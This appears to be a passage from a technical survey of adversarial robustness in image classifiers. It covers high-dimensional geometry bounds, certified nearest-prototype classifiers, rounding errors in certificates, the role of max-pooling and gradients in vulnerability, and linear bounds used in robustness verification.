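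The change becomes harder to see at higher resolution. A Euclidean change of 1 spread evenly over 3,072 numbers changes each by 0.018, or between four and five brightness steps. Spread over the 150,528 numbers of a 224 × 224 colour image, it changes each by less than one step.

Shafahi and colleagues studied resolution by enlarging MNIST digits, replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. They proved that if a perturbation of Euclidean size ε can fool every possible classifier of the original digits with a certain probability, then one of size bε can fool every possible classifier of the enlarged digits with at least that probability, and vice versa. This holds because a classifier for either size can be adapted to the other. A classifier for the original digits can handle enlarged ones by first averaging each block, which shrinks a perturbation by a factor of at least b.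 In the other direction, the original digits can be enlarged before they are classified, which makes a perturbation b times as large.

Since the enlarged image is also b times as large in Euclidean norm, the best achievable robustness relative to image size does not change. Ordinary training nevertheless produced far more vulnerable classifiers on the enlarged digits. With adversarial training, the size of the perturbation needed to change the label doubled each time the image width doubled, as the theorem predicts. Real high-resolution photographs may contain extra detail that helps to tell classes apart, but any benefit comes from that detail, not from the number of dimensions.

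### When almost every point is near a border

For some spaces, one can prove that most points are near a border whatever the classifier. On the unit sphere in n dimensions, consider a region that covers at least half the surface and add all points within a distance ε of it, measured along the surface. The isoperimetric inequality implies that the enlarged region is at least as big as an enlarged half-sphere. The share left over is at most

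√(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

In three dimensions, 45% of the unit sphere's surface lies more than 0.1 from a given half-sphere, but in 3,072 dimensions less than one part in seven million does. This is because the squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has size about 1/√n, which is 0.018 for n = 3,072. Almost all points are therefore close to the equator that bounds the half-sphere.

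Shafahi and colleagues apply this to any class whose label covers at most half the sphere. All the other labels together cover at least half, so nearly every point is within a short distance of them. Images fill a cube instead of a sphere, but a similar result holds there. For Euclidean perturbations of size ε, a random member of the class is either misclassified already or can be pushed to another label with a probability of at least

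1 − U · exp(−2πε²)/(2πε).

Here U is the highest density of the class relative to a uniform distribution over the cube. If U is 1, the probability is 99.97% at ε = 1, which is a small distance in a cube with 3,072 dimensions, where opposite corners are about 55 apart.

The size of U matters most. U is moderate only if the class fills a sizeable share of the cube, but a random point in the cube looks like television static and nothing like a photograph. If the images of a class are spread evenly over a smaller cube in which each number covers only half its full range, then U is 2³⁰⁷², and the formula gives no guarantee for ε below about 18. The usual limit in tests on CIFAR-10, a change of 8/255 in every number, has a Euclidean size of only 1.74.

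Natural images may even lie on a surface with no volume, which would make U infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each pixel to give the surface some thickness. This makes U finite, but noise of up to 0.25 in either direction can still leave it as high as 2³⁰⁷².

The theorem is also weak for the ℓ∞ norm. At 8/255, the guaranteed probability is below zero even for U = 1, partly because some borders have few points near them in this norm. For example, if a classifier's output depends only on whether the top left pixel is brighter than 0.5, just 6.3% of the cube lies within 8/255 of its border.

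Shafahi and colleagues found some experimental support for the role of U. They enlarged MNIST digits to 56 × 56, giving them 3,136 dimensions, about as many as CIFAR-10 images have. Both sets have ten classes, but CIFAR-10 classifiers were still far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Neighbouring pixels are more strongly correlated in the enlarged digits, so the digits should be more concentrated and have a larger U. However, other differences between digits and photographs may also have affected the result, and nobody knows the value of U for either set.

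*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) later applied the same geometry to convolutional networks with random weights, but its results do not establish the same for trained networks.

### Errors that are rare but close

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, asked how far a typical point is from the nearest misclassified one. Their artificial data consist of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the task is to tell which sphere a point is on. A border at radius 1.15 separates the two classes perfectly. But if a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

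Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of 0.10, and a rate of one in ten million gives 0.23. Making errors 100,000 times rarer therefore only slightly more than doubles the distance.

A ReLU network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. An attack that stayed on the inner sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from its starting points. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

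This bound does not limit a classifier with no errors, and Gilmer and colleagues trained one. It computes a weighted sum of squares, which suits spheres, and with unlimited training data it learned to separate them perfectly. The same kind of network trained on only a million points made no errors on 20 million random test points, but most of its 500 weights were outside the range needed for perfect accuracy, and an attack could find errors.

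The bound probably explains little about real images. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the digits, yet the average distance from a digit to the nearest error is 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, that distance was only 1.3. The geometry of the digits would therefore allow about five times the distance at a similar error rate. Adversarial training can improve robustness without reducing the ordinary error rate, which also suggests that networks have not reached a geometric limit.

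### Prototypes with a guaranteed radius

One can choose a classifier for which an input's distance to the border is easy to calculate, instead of bounding that distance for all classifiers. A nearest-prototype classifier stores labeled vectors and gives each input the label of the nearest one. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) points out that using training examples as the prototypes fails for the two spheres. In high dimensions, two random points on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart, but a point on the outer sphere is only about 1.64 from a random point on the inner one, so outer points tend to get the wrong label. Prototypes can also be learned, in which case they need not be training examples.

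For labels, the half-margin bound counts only prototypes with a different label as rivals. Because the proof by Saralajew and colleagues also covers seminorms, it can give certificates against some kinds of change, however large. For example, if the distance between two images ignores their average brightness, adding the same amount to every pixel has size zero under that distance, so it cannot change the label as long as no pixel reaches its limit.

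The certificate can also help to detect attacks. If an input has a half-margin above ε, no image within ε of it has a different label. An attacker limited to changes of size ε therefore cannot have produced it from an image with a different label. The system can reject inputs with smaller half-margins, but it will also reject some unaltered images.

Saralajew and colleagues used generalized learning vector quantization (GLVQ), an established training method that lowers (d⁺ − d⁻)/(d⁺ + d⁻), where d⁺ is the distance to the nearest prototype with the correct label and d⁻ is the distance to the nearest one with a wrong label. Voráček and Hein instead maximised a lower bound on the distance to the label border. They capped this bound for each image so that training would not enlarge the margins of a few images already far from the border instead of those of the other images.

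Their bound is often much larger than half the margin because crossing into another cell need not change the label. Suppose an input is at 0 on a line, with "cat" prototypes at 0 and 2 and a "dog" prototype at 3. Half the margin is 1.5, but at 1.5 the nearest prototype is the cat at 2, and the label changes only at 2.5. To be labelled "dog", the input has to cross the border between the dog prototype and each cat prototype. The distance to the farthest of these borders is therefore a safe distance.

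For Euclidean distance, Voráček and Hein can also compute the exact smallest change that alters the label, which took about half a second per MNIST digit with 4,000 prototypes. This change averaged 1.99 over the test set. Half the margin averaged 0.39, while their quick bound, which accounts for the limits on brightness, averaged 1.96.

The table shows how many MNIST digits each method labels correctly and certifies at three Euclidean radii. A change of 1.58 corresponds to about 14 brightness steps in each of the 784 pixels. Randomised smoothing labels an image by a vote over many noisy copies of it, and its certificates have a small probability of being wrong.

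| Classifier | Unaltered digits | Radius 1.5 | Radius 1.58 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes trained on the larger bound | 97.3% | 75.5% | 73.0% | 56.1% |
| GLVQ prototypes | 95.8% | 69.7% | 67.1% | 53.5% |
| Nearest training image | 96.9% | 52.1% | 47.3% | 23.7% |
| Best network with a deterministic certificate | 97.0% | not given | 62.8% | not given |
| Randomised smoothing, less noise | 98.7% | 81.8% | not given | 0% |
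| Randomised smoothing, more noise | 93.7% | 62.7% | not given | 44.9% |

For the GLVQ prototypes, the half-margin bound certified only 34.4% of digits at radius 1.58, while the exact calculation certified 67.1% for the same classifier. Certified accuracy can therefore understate a classifier's robustness when the proof is weak.

The same Euclidean prototypes also have certificates in other norms. Voráček and Hein certified 85.8% of digits against every change with an ℓ1 size of up to 1, an ℓ2 size of up to 0.3 or an ℓ∞ size of up to 0.1. A neural network trained for all three norms reached 79.2%. But when both the classifier and the attack used the ℓ∞ distance, prototypes certified only 78.7% of digits against changes of up to 0.3, compared with 93.1% for the distance-based networks of Zhang and colleagues.

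Distances between pixel values poorly reflect what a photograph shows, and the GLVQ prototypes labelled only 48.6% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Voráček and Hein therefore switched to LPIPS, a distance that agrees better with human judgements of similarity. LPIPS passes both images through a fixed AlexNet, rescales the features at each position to unit length and takes a Euclidean distance between the results.

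With this distance, accuracy on unaltered images rose to 80.3%. The researchers certified 40.5% of images against perturbations limited in LPIPS, while an adversarially trained 50-layer network kept only 9.8% accuracy under attack at the same limit. These certificates do not carry over to limits on pixel changes, evidently because a tiny change in the pixels can be a large one in AlexNet's features. Attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 1/255 reduced accuracy to 49%, and those that could change it by up to 8/255 reduced accuracy to 0%.

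### Dividing by the encoder's slope

In a prototype classifier with a deep encoder, a safe radius of r in feature space guarantees a safe radius of only r/L in pixel space, because the encoder can stretch a pixel change by up to its Lipschitz constant L. With r = 0.5 and L = 10, for example, the pixel radius is 0.05. Multiplying all features and prototypes by 10 would raise r to 5 and L to 100, leaving the pixel radius unchanged, so the guarantee improves only if r grows relative to L.

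Khan and colleagues tried to reduce L through training. They add random noise to each training image and compare how far the pixels and the features move. If the features move more than 0.032 times as far as the pixels, the training objective adds a penalty. This takes less computation than adversarial training, which searches for a harmful perturbation at every step.

On MNIST, the resulting prototype classifier correctly labelled 98.1% of unaltered digits and about 53% under a PGD attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.20. The accuracy of every classifier trained without the penalty fell to nearly zero under the same attack. The gains were less consistent on photographs. The table shows the prototype classifiers' accuracy on unaltered images and the average Euclidean change that the Carlini–Wagner attack needed to alter the label. Imagenette is a set of ten easy ImageNet classes.

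| Dataset | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, penalty | Change needed, no penalty | Change needed, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.8% | 98.1% | 1.57 | 2.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.2% | 76.5% | 0.194 | 0.194 |
| Imagenette | 76.4% | 67.2% | 0.387 | 0.414 |

These figures are not certificates, because the penalty does not guarantee that the slope stays within the target of 0.032. After training, the slope still exceeded the target for 25% of the noisy pairs on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. Raising the penalty's weight from 1 to 100 reduced this share on Imagenette from 98% to 13%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 76% to 31%.

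Even if every noisy pair met the target, the encoder could be much steeper in other directions. For example, a linear encoder might stretch one direction tenfold and ignore all the others. Random noise in 784 dimensions has only a small component in that direction, so the typical stretch is 10/√784, or about 0.36. An attacker who knows the direction can change the input along it and get the full tenfold stretch. A valid certificate therefore needs a proven bound on L, from either the network's design or a calculation.

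The attacks may also have been too weak to reveal the true robustness, because Khan and colleagues ran each with a single random start and did not use AutoAttack. Prototype classifiers were more robust than a linear classifier on the same features, even without the penalty. This difference could be a real advantage of prototypes, but some of it could also come from how well the attacks worked on each classifier.

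### When rounding breaks the proof

A guarantee proved in exact arithmetic can fail when a computer calculates the radius. Suppose a classifier assigns a label according to the sign of 3x − 2. The input x = 0 is 2/3 from the border, but a program that rounds to four decimal places reports a radius of 0.6667. The point x = 0.66669 is inside that radius, yet its score is positive, at 0.00007, so its label differs from the label at x = 0.

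Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein looked for such failures systematically in *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022). Their attack moves an input by almost exactly the computed radius in the most harmful direction, then tries many neighbouring floating-point numbers. For random linear classifiers with up to 100 input features, it found a violation in about half the cases. Some of these violations arise only because the software also rounds the size of the perturbation. When the researchers required the true size to be within the radius, the attack's success rate fell to about 5%.

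Trained classifiers had the same problem. On MNIST, the attack succeeded for up to 23% of the images with a linear classifier, or 0.16% under the stricter requirement. For neural networks, Jin and colleagues first found a perturbation that changed the label, then used a verification program to check whether any perturbation of that size could do so. For an ordinarily trained network with 100 hidden units, the program wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images. These failures occur at the very edge of the certified region, so they matter less when a computed radius is well above the perturbation limit of interest.

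Subtracting a small safety allowance from every radius does not reliably protect against rounding error, which depends on the number of operations and the size of the numbers. Jin and colleagues constructed linear classifiers for which the error reached about 1,000. They recommend interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit, always rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up. The program reports the lower limit of the radius. For the random linear classifiers, this reduced the attack's success rate to zero.

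Applying interval arithmetic only to the radius does not account for the classifier's rounding error when it processes the perturbed image. Just inside the border, that error can still change the label, as in the false certificates that Murray found. A complete guarantee also requires bounding the rounding error in the scores and subtracting that bound from the margin before calculating the radius.

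## Do selection steps explain adversarial vulnerability?

A change in the scores causes an error when it changes the final choice of label, but something earlier in the network has to turn a barely visible change in the pixels into that change in the scores. Turnbull and Čevora suspect that max-pooling is one of the steps responsible. A max-pooling layer's output never changes by more than the largest change among its inputs, but a change in which input is largest might still do harm, for example by replacing the response to a cat's ear with the response to a patch of noise.

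If such flips cause many adversarial errors, replacing max-pooling with a step that doesn't select a winner should make a network harder to fool. Networks designed without max-pooling should also be more robust than similar networks that have it. And if one could hold the winners fixed during an attack, that should prevent many of the errors.

Removing max-pooling does not remove kinks from a network, because

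max(a, b) = a + max(0, b − a),

and the last term is a ReLU. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) uses such pairwise maxima to rewrite 2 × 2 max-pooling exactly as two extra ReLU layers. A comparison with and without max-pooling therefore tests whether picking a winner in each window matters, and not whether kinks in general do.

### Replacing max-pooling with convolutions

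In *The Theoretical Expressiveness of Maxpooling*, Matoba, Dimitriadis and Fleuret (2022) expected max-pooling to protect a network against adversarial changes, because a small change to the input can affect a pooled output only through the largest entry. They took a network with four max-pooling layers and trained three variants on CIFAR-10. The first replaced pooling with convolutions that cover several positions, and the second used convolutions that cover only one. The third mostly replaced each pooling layer and the convolution before it with a single stride-2 convolution.

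They attacked all four networks with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full permitted amount in the direction that increases the loss. The table shows averages over three training runs. The perturbation sizes are not on the usual 0-to-1 brightness scale, since the paper's tests on MNIST go up to 10.

| Network | Parameters | Unaltered images | FGSM, size 0.1 | FGSM, size 0.3 |
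|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-pooling | 4.7 million | 94.5% | 62.0% | 48.0% |
| Larger convolutions | 10.2 million | 93.4% | 62.7% | 48.4% |
| Strided convolutions | 4.9 million | 89.2% | 54.9% | 38.9% |
| Single-position convolutions | 5.3 million | 87.5% | 49.6% | 33.8% |

Removing max-pooling did not improve robust accuracy much in any variant, and lowered it in two. But those two networks were also five to seven percentage points less accurate on unaltered images, so attacks don't account for the whole gap. The variant with larger convolutions came close to the original on unaltered images and matched it under attack, but it had more than twice as many parameters. In a smaller network, robust accuracy under attacks of size 0.1 was nearly the same with max-pooling (45.6%), added convolutions (45.2%) and strided convolutions (46.0%).

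FGSM is also a poor test of robustness. *First line of defense* (2024) attacked an ordinarily trained 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 4/255. Accuracy was 20.72% under FGSM, 0.02% under PGD and 0.00% under AutoAttack. FGSM takes a single step, which can miss a change of winner in a pooling window, so it may overstate robustness especially for networks with max-pooling. As with k-WTA, an attack that fails to find errors does not show that there are none. The results of Matoba and colleagues therefore do not support the idea that max-pooling causes vulnerability, but they are only weak evidence that it protects against attacks.

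*Pool Me Wisely* (2025), the most recent comparison of pooling methods, has the same limitation. It tested six ways of pooling a transformer's outputs, including the average and the maximum, and found that FGSM's success rate varied among them. The paper suggests that the maximum can either amplify a perturbation or ignore it, depending on whether the perturbation reaches the selected entry.

### Maximum or average?

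Average pooling has a small but fairly consistent advantage under stronger attacks. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Vulnerability under Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the max-pooling layers of adversarially trained networks with average pooling and retrained the networks. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness from Feature Maps of Convolutional Layers*, changed only the last pooling step, which reduces each feature map to one number before the classifier. The table shows robust accuracy for input changes of up to 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

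| Comparison | Network | PGD steps | Maximum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Small MNIST network | 100 | 81.98% | 87.48% |
| Zheng and colleagues | VGG16 | 100 | 45.69% | 47.09% |
| Zheng and colleagues | WideResNet | 100 | 51.65% | 52.59% |
| Xu and colleagues | ResNet18, last maps 4 × 4 | 20 | 53.29% | 53.50% |
| Xu and colleagues | ResNet18, last maps 16 × 16 | 20 | 50.17% | 54.96% |
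| Xu and colleagues | Small vision transformer | 20 | 33.03% | 34.15% |

On MNIST, the gap was 5.5 points under 100 steps of PGD but 0.1 under FGSM, so a one-step test would not have revealed it. The 4.8-point gap for ResNet18 with 16 × 16 maps is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the version with the maximum was also 4.1 points less accurate on unaltered images. Its robust accuracy was 64% of its ordinary accuracy, compared with 66% for the version with the average.

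Xu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to prefer the average. Suppose that random noise in the image changes the entries of an H × W feature map independently, by amounts that average zero and span a range R. The probability that the pooled value changes by at least γ is then at most

2 · exp(−2HWγ²/R²) for the average, and

(R/γ) · √(ln √(2HW)) for the maximum.

As the map grows, the bound for the average shrinks and the bound for the maximum increases, so the paper concludes that large maps suit the average but not the maximum. For a 4 × 4 map with R = 1 and γ = 0.5, the bounds are 0.0007 and 2.6. The second is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. The same problem affects every map with at least four entries, since the second bound is above 1 for every change up to R and larger changes cannot occur. The theorem therefore supports the conclusion about the average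 but establishes nothing about the maximum. The experiments are better evidence that the maximum suits large maps less well.

*Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) has a more useful analysis for separating the effect of flips from the effect of not averaging. When independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to the four entries of a window, the noise partly cancels in the average, which has a typical error of 0.05. If one entry leads by so much that the winner never changes, the maximum is just that entry plus its noise, so its typical error is 0.10. If all four entries tie, so that noise alone decides the winner, the maximum's typical error is about 0.125. Most of the difference in error between the maximum and the average is therefore present without any flips.

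Strided convolutions make a better control, since they neither average their inputs nor select the largest. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with three downsampling layers that used strided convolutions, max-pooling or average pooling, with 20 networks of each kind. All were about equally accurate on unaltered images. Average pooling made the networks more robust, but neither strided convolutions nor max-pooling did. If flips in which input is selected were the main problem, the strided networks should have been more robust too.

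They explain the effect of averaging through the gradient. Averaging four entries multiplies each by 1/4, whereas the random starting weights of a convolution with four inputs are typically about 1/√4 = 1/2 in size. Each averaging layer should therefore halve the network's gradient, and three should reduce it to an eighth. After training, the networks were more vulnerable than this calculation suggests, because training had increased their gradients about tenfold.

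None of these comparisons tested the maximum against an alternative under AutoAttack, and no such comparison appears to have been published. The closest result comes from *First line of defense*, which varied the stride of a max-pooling step inside a specially designed first layer. Under AutoAttack at 2/255, accuracy was 27.12% with stride 1 and 29.06% with stride 2. The paper attributes the improvement to the greater reduction in the feature map's size. The smaller overlap between pooling windows, which lowers the layer's Euclidean Lipschitz constant, may also contribute.

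Taking the maximum can even be a defence if the attacker's options are limited. *More Is Never Less* (2026) studies malware detectors under attacks that can add harmless features to a program but cannot remove anything. If a malicious feature contributes 5 to a sum, ten added features worth −0.6 each bring the sum down to −1, while the maximum stays at 5. Added features cannot lower the maximum, so the attack works only if the classifier gives a lower malware score when the maximum rises. An attacker who can make any pixel brighter or darker is not limited to additions.

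### Networks that have no max-pooling

Max-pooling has become less common in image classifiers, which makes the second prediction easy to check. In their standard forms, the vision transformers ViT and Swin and the convolutional network ConvNeXt have no max-pooling. They also use a smooth activation function instead of ReLU, so they lack its kinks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) gives figures for adversarially trained versions of these models on ImageNet, with changes of up to 4/255.

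| Network | Unaltered images | AutoAttack | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 49.7% | 25.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% | 18.7 |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% | 17.4 |

Even after adversarial training, each network loses much of its accuracy to changes half as large as the usual limit on CIFAR-10, and without that training the losses are far greater. The 20-layer network that AutoAttack reduced to 0.00% accuracy belongs to a family that normally has no max-pooling. The sigmoid network that Szegedy and colleagues fooled completely in 2013 had neither pooling nor ReLU.

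Max-pooling is therefore not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. Comparing these networks with older ones cannot show how much max-pooling adds to vulnerability where it is present, because the networks differ in too many other ways. Only matched comparisons can measure that, and in those above, the effect was usually a few percentage points.

### Many small changes that add up

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a different explanation, which needs no selection step. Suppose a unit adds up 10,000 inputs, each multiplied by a weight of 1 or −1. An attacker changes every input by 0.01, raising it where the weight is 1 and lowering it where the weight is −1. Each change raises the sum by 0.01, for a total of 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. If the signs of the changes were random, most would cancel and the sum would typically move by only √10,000 × 0.01 = 1.

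If the inputs have a typical size of 1 and vary independently around zero, the unit's response is typically about √10,000 = 100. Changing each input by 1% of its typical size can therefore change the response by 100, which is as large as the response typically is.

Goodfellow and colleagues expected the damage to grow in proportion to the number of inputs. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected this by noting that units with more inputs normally start with smaller weights. With d inputs, the typical weight is about 1/√d, which keeps the normal response near 1. An aligned change of 0.01 per input then moves the response by d × 0.01 × 1/√d = 0.01√d.

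| Inputs | Typical weight | Normal response | Effect of random changes | Effect of aligned changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.01 | 10 |

In a unit that has no kink and does not select among its inputs, the effect of aligned changes grows with the square root of the number of inputs, while the effect of random changes stays the same. This fits the observation by Szegedy and colleagues that the direction of a perturbation matters far more than its size.

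A deep ReLU network is linear within each region where no unit switches on or off. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same square-root growth holds for ReLU networks with random starting weights, whether or not the convolutions have a stride. Their proof assumes that each ReLU blocks half of its inputs, independently of the weights.

The researchers enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, then trained a separate network for each size. After ordinary training, the summed size of the gradient grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability increased with it. Adversarial training weakened this growth and could eventually remove it, which agrees with the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues that enlarging an image in this way need not make it harder to classify robustly. The networks contained max-pooling, but their gradients grew as predicted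 for networks without it.

A second experiment tested the role of slope more directly, using networks with strided convolutions and no max-pooling. If a perturbation can change each pixel by up to ε, the training error can increase, in a linear approximation, by at most ε times the sum of the absolute entries of its gradient with respect to the pixels. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained some networks with a penalty on this gradient and others on perturbed images. The average size of the gradient almost determined how vulnerable a network was, regardless of the training method. Penalising the gradient also gave the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability as training against a seven-step PGD attack.

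The perturbations in that experiment were at most 0.5% of the brightness range, or just over one brightness step. The linear approximation gets worse over larger distances. At 4/255, PGD is much more effective than FGSM, which shows that an attacker gains a lot by recomputing the gradient at each step. Kinks and other bends therefore affect which perturbations succeed, although a steep slope near the image explains much of the vulnerability.

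### How often the pooling winners change

The position of the winning value in a max-pooling window often changes during an attack. Zheng and colleagues compared the winners for unaltered MNIST digits with those for the same digits after 40 steps of PGD, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. The winner was in a different position in 40.9% of the windows in the first pooling layer and 18.1% in the second. They suggest that these changes cause the network to drop features it needs for the correct label, which "likely" makes these layers more vulnerable.

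The idea that selection steps explain adversarial vulnerability remains a guess, because the measurement shows only that flips accompany the errors. The paper gives no flip rate for random noise of the same size or for failed attacks. In the blank areas of the digit images, where many pooling windows contain tied values, a tiny perturbation can change the winner while barely changing the pooled value. The permitted change of 0.3 is nearly a third of the full brightness range and would disturb these areas considerably.

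A flip is also a poor measure of how much a window's output has changed. In the window (0.80, 0.79, 0.20, 0.10), a flip can change the output by only 0.01, while adding 0.30 to every entry changes it by 0.30 without causing a flip. An attack could therefore badly disrupt a network without causing any flips, or cause thousands of flips without changing the network's label.

Zheng and colleagues also tried to measure which layers the damage arises in. For each layer, they trained an image generator to rebuild a digit from the layer's output, keeping the features relevant to the label. They then gave these digits to the original classifier. If its accuracy was much lower for digits rebuilt from one layer than from the layer before, they attributed the drop to that layer. The table shows the results under the same attack. The second and fourth convolutional layers include max-pooling.

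| Layer | Drop, ordinary training | Drop, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 47.4 points | 4.9 points |
| Convolution 2 and max-pooling | 26.3 points | 1.1 points |
| Convolution 3 | 4.7 points | 0.1 points |
| Convolution 4 and max-pooling | 11.7 points | 1.3 points |
| First fully connected layer | 5.6 points | 2.5 points |

The largest drop occurs in the first convolution, before any pooling. Both layers with max-pooling have larger drops than the third convolution, which is consistent with the idea that pooling may contribute to the vulnerability. But the method does not separate the effect of pooling from that of the convolution in the same layer, and the generators' errors also affect the figures.

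Zheng and colleagues did not do the causal test of running the network on the perturbed image while forcing every pooling window to read the position that won on the unaltered image. If the correct label returned, the changes in winning position would have been necessary for the error. If the label stayed wrong, the changed values at the original positions would have been enough to cause it.

### Smoother activations in adversarial training

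Kinks can still matter indirectly by making a network harder to train. Adversarial training uses gradients twice, first to find a harmful perturbation and then to adjust the weights. ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at its kink, so a gradient computed on one side poorly predicts how the function behaves on the other. The smooth function SiLU, x/(1 + e⁻ˣ), has a similar overall shape, but its slope rises only from 0.495 to 0.505 between −0.01 and 0.01.

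Xu and colleagues cite earlier work on PSSiLU, a version of SiLU whose shape the network adjusts during training. PSSiLU increased robustness significantly when extra training images were available. The gain cannot come from a lower Lipschitz constant of SiLU itself, because its steepest slope is about 1.10, slightly more than ReLU's. Easier training is a plausible reason, although the adjustable shape may also have helped.

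Average pooling may have a similar advantage. When a network reduces a 16 × 16 map to its maximum, only one of the 256 positions receives a gradient. Averaging sends a gradient to all of them, so both the simulated attack and the correction to the weights depend on the whole map. The comparisons of trained networks do not separate this effect from the average's lower sensitivity to noise.

### Bounding a maximum in a proof

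Max-pooling also makes it harder to prove that a network is robust. An exact proof would have to cover every combination of pooling winners and active ReLU units that a perturbation could produce, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the usual workaround of replacing the exact set of possible outputs with a larger set that is easier to calculate. If the correct label has the highest score throughout the larger set, no permitted perturbation can change the label. Otherwise, the network may still be robust, because the larger set includes outputs that the network can never produce.

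For a pooling window, the calculation starts with a lower limit l and an upper limit u for each entry under the permitted perturbations. It then needs one linear function that is never below the maximum and another that is never above it. *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (Xiao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple choice of these two functions, called MaxLin.

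Let entry i have the largest upper limit and entry j the second largest. If l_i is at least u_j, no other entry can overtake entry i, so the maximum equals x_i and the bound is exact. This is the case in which the winner cannot flip. Otherwise, the upper bound is

u_j + (u_i − u_j)/(u_i − l_i) · (x_i − l_i).

This line rises from u_j when x_i is at its lower limit to u_i when x_i is at its upper limit. It never falls below u_j, so it is at least as large as every other entry. It is also never below x_i, because it starts at or above x_i and the two meet at the upper limit. For the lower bound, MaxLin uses the entry whose limits have the highest midpoint, which is valid because the maximum is at least as large as every entry.

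Suppose each entry of the window (0.80, 0.79, 0.20, 0.10) can change by up to 0.05. The first entry, x₁, then lies between 0.75 and 0.85, and the second between 0.74 and 0.84. Since 0.75 is below 0.84, the second entry can exceed the first, and the upper bound on the maximum is 0.84 + 0.1 · (x₁ − 0.75). When x₁ is 0.75, the upper and lower bounds are 0.84 and 0.75, a gap of 0.09. If the second entry were 0.60 instead of 0.79, it could reach only 0.65, so the first entry would always be the largest and the bounds would coincide.

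The program substitutes these linear functions backwards through the layers to bound the scores in terms of the pixels. In a small example by Xiao, Ma and colleagues, the correct label's score lies between −1 and 4.49 and the other label's between −2.99 and 2.5. The ranges overlap, so the program cannot certify the label and has to try a smaller perturbation limit. It repeats this search 15 times to find the largest limit it can certify.

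Tighter bounds on the maximum can therefore enlarge the certified radius without changing the network. Xiao, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks with Tight Linear Approximation*, had already found the bounds that leave the least space around the maximum for that step alone. Their method, Ti-Lin, enlarged certified radii for networks with max-pooling by up to 253.54%. MaxLin instead minimises the space left by a ReLU and the following max-pooling together, which gives better results because the errors of the two steps interact. The table shows certified radii in the ℓ∞ norm, each averaged over about ten images, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. CNN-Cert is an earlier method.

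| Network | CNN-Cert | Ti-Lin | MaxLin | MaxLin radius in brightness steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 layers | 0.01288 | 0.01817 | 0.02712 | 6.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers | 0.00115 | 0.00146 | 0.00169 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-10, 8 layers | 0.00056 | 0.00070 | 0.00085 | 0.22 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 7 layers | 0.00077 | 0.00123 | 0.00128 | 0.33 |

For the MNIST network, MaxLin more than doubles the radius that CNN-Cert can prove. The radii for colour photographs remain less than half the smallest brightness change an ordinary image file can record. For Tiny ImageNet, the calculation took about three hours per 64 × 64 pixel image.
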